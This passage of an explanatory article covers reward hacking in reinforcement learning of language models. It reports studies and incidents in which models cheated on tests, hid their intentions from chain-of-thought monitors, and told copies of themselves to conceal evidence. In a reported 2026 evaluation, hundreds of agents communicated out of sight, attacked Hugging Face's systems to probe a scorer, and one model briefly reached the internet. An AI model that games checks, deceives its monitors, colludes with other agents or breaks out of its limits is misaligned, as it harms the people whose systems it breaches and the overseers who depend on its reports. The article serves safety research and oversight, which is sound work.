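The shortcut has no advantage on a task the model can already do, so it doesn't spread there, but it soon takes over on a task the model almost never solves. Part of the difference comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Without it, the extra advantage would be 0.4 in the second row and 0.89 in the last, so hard tasks would still favour the shortcut, but less strongly. In a real run, honest attempts also improve, and the outcome depends partly on whether they improve faster than the shortcut does.

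If a task is impossible, a model can earn a reward only by taking a shortcut. Filtering by difficulty may not remove such tasks. For example, an impossible problem on which the model cheats successfully 15% of the time could pass Microsoft AI's filter, because its pass rate alone makes it look like a solvable problem of suitable difficulty.

### From one shortcut to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to special-case a test may learn only that trick, or it may learn something broader, such as looking for a way around any check. In November 2025, Anthropic reported evidence of broader learning in models that learned to cheat in coding environments and then misbehaved in other ways. A developer who tolerates some cheating because the model still programs well may therefore cause problems in quite different kinds of work.

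Reasoning models often write down what they are about to do in their chain of thought, so developers can try to prevent cheating by penalising any plan to cheat that appears there. OpenAI found in another 2025 study that this penalty taught the model to hide its intentions.

Penalizing a model for stating that it intends to cheat can teach it to cheat silently. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 attempts and states its intention in 18 of them. If the developer gives those 18 a reward of 0, the two silent cheats still earn 1, so training makes silent cheating more likely. Honest solutions also earn 1, so some of the cheating may disappear. But on a task with hardly any honest solutions, the silent cheats are nearly all that is left to reinforce. The developer then sees the model state its intention to cheat less often and may conclude that the problem has gone away.

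For this reason, METR (2026) considers it good practice that OpenAI doesn't train its models against their chains of thought. METR came to this view while testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which had some obvious faults, including cheating and concealing its misbehaviour. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these faults, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

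### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the number of hours a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tried to estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

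The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Such a gap can arise when, for example, a model solves three of ten equally long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are then beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it, or well within it, respectively.

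METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which can underestimate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes that an answer obtained by cheating is as good as a solution. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval has an upper end of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

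METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Judging by other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it doubts that GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of other leading models. It adds that the wording of a task and the surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

The same uncertainty affects training. If nobody looks for cheating, a developer's chart of rising pass rates shows honest solutions and shortcuts added together.

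### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit security flaws. Unlike a training run, the evaluation did not update the models' weights. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products.

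Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

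Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer before then. OpenAI found that these tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Agents that could not solve their task rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning.

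Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation under the same title, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

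They were also wrong about that program. OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which did not check how an agent had found its answer. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days even though this could not raise their scores.

OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning metagaming, meaning that a model thinks about how it will be scored or supervised as well as about the task. In its research, OpenAI argues that metagaming isn't harmful in itself, but that a model can't get around a safeguard without it. OpenAI also warns that models may stop writing this reasoning in readable form as training continues. The models in the Hugging Face case did write it in readable form, so investigators could study their motives.

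Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing quickly took part. Others refused, and a few argued against particular steps or tried to stop the transfer of private data.

### What training contributed

OpenAI has found signs that the behaviour began during reinforcement learning. Agents left the first message for one another during a training run on 12 May, almost two months before the evaluation. OpenAI later searched the records of a run that contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating became more common as training went on. The agents mostly searched for hidden files or scoring code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI says this may have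 made the model more likely to use similar methods in the evaluation.

Unauthorised communication increased during the same kind of training. OpenAI believes it grew out of tasks in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, the agents carried a skill from those tasks over to new situations where it was unwelcome.

None of this proves that rewarding cheating during training caused the attack. Proving it would require comparing the model with one trained the same way but without those rewards, and OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison. The outside investigators did not examine the earlier training incidents, so no one has independently confirmed OpenAI's account of them.

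In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The behavior therefore depends heavily on the instructions and tools around the model, as well as on its training. Even a hundredfold reduction isn't a complete solution for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at a time.

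### How reinforcement learning changed in 2026

OpenAI had trouble with persistent models before it knew about the attack. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests hadn't covered. A model that keeps trying has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests and then restored limited access.

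After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run remained on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. The post cites both the incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, but that the incident had underscored how urgent they were.

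OpenAI now requires stronger evidence, at every stage of training, that a model behaves as intended. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, even though this takes considerable compute. Other models read the agents' actions and reasoning and raise an alarm if something looks dangerous. For the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For Astra, OpenAI added an alignment test that the model had to pass before it could be used more widely inside the company.

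OpenAI is also making more use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The size of such a reward matters. Suppose a shortcut would pass 90% of the time, but the second grader catches four out of five shortcuts and gives them no reward. Taking the shortcut then earns 0.18 on average. If stopping earns 0.5, the model will learn to stop on impossible tasks. But if it earned 0.5 for stopping on any task, it would also learn to give up on a solvable task where its honest attempts succeed 10% of the time. So the grader has to identify which tasks are broken, and this may be unclear for problems that no model has solved. Developers could break some tasks on purpose so that they know the right response.

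OpenAI stopped again in September, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal research model briefly used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Singh's Reuters report dates the incident to 2 September, while The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates it to 20 September. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October with the live internet cut off.

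Its models now practise web research on stored copies of web pages. The Hans India quotes the company as saying that the responsible approach is to train frontier models "with no internet access", given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Stored pages also ensure that every rollout starts from the same content. But a model can't use them to learn how a live website responds to an order or a filled-in form, so developers depend even more on clones for such tasks.

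The new barriers aren't perfect. OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it has fixed. METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, Singh reports. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training environments. It also delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

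OpenAI has since proposed that developers make a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers normally make one for a finished design, such as a railway signalling system, but a model in training changes with every update. A case that was sound at the start of a run could be out of date by the end, which is a reason to require new ones at intervals. Safety cases would also face METR's problem with well-behaved models, since a low rate of detected cheating could mean either that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR argues that an ordinary test before release can't distinguish the two, and that doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

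### Whether better verifiers will be enough

One reason for optimism is that most reward hacks start with an ordinary mistake in a task, such as an answer left in the version history, too few tests or a problem with no solution. Developers can find many of these mistakes with checks like those Microsoft AI ran on its coding environments. Models can also read millions of attempts for signs of cheating, which no human team could do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

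That estimate is less reassuring than it sounds because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. It was partly testing them on the case they were built for, and the next case may look different. The agents also got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about, which a review of the environment would probably have missed.

Greater capability can reduce cheating as well as increase it. A model that solves a task honestly 90% of the time gains no extra reward from a shortcut that passes the verifier just as often. If developers kept the same tasks, improvement alone would remove much of the advantage of cheating. But they keep replacing easy tasks with harder ones, where shortcuts offer a larger advantage. Each generation of models can also find shortcuts that its predecessor would have missed, so reviewers have to improve at least as fast as the models do.

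Better verifiers seem most promising where a complete check exists, as with formal proofs, or where developers can easily add random tests. They are less likely to be enough for long tasks with many tools, because the verifier checks only the result while the model can affect much of the environment that produces it. Even a few remaining flaws could matter if cheating in one environment leads to misbehaviour elsewhere, as Anthropic's study suggests it can.

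Some people inside the laboratories doubt that the problem can be solved in time. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* summarises a November 2026 Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with discussions at the two companies. Many employees reportedly believe that unreleased models are too powerful to release safely. Their two main concerns are that reinforcement learning can teach advanced models to game rewards and bypass guardrails, and that the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning and give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

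Some sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want AI companies to stop training new models. One researcher, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" and that many current safety methods would then stop working. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it may delay or withhold releases even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

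These claims are consistent with what OpenAI and METR have published, but they come from unnamed staff, and the accounts of the report contain no measurements. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing how often successive models cheat on the same tasks and how often they solve them honestly. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested is some evidence, but results from one model can't establish a trend.
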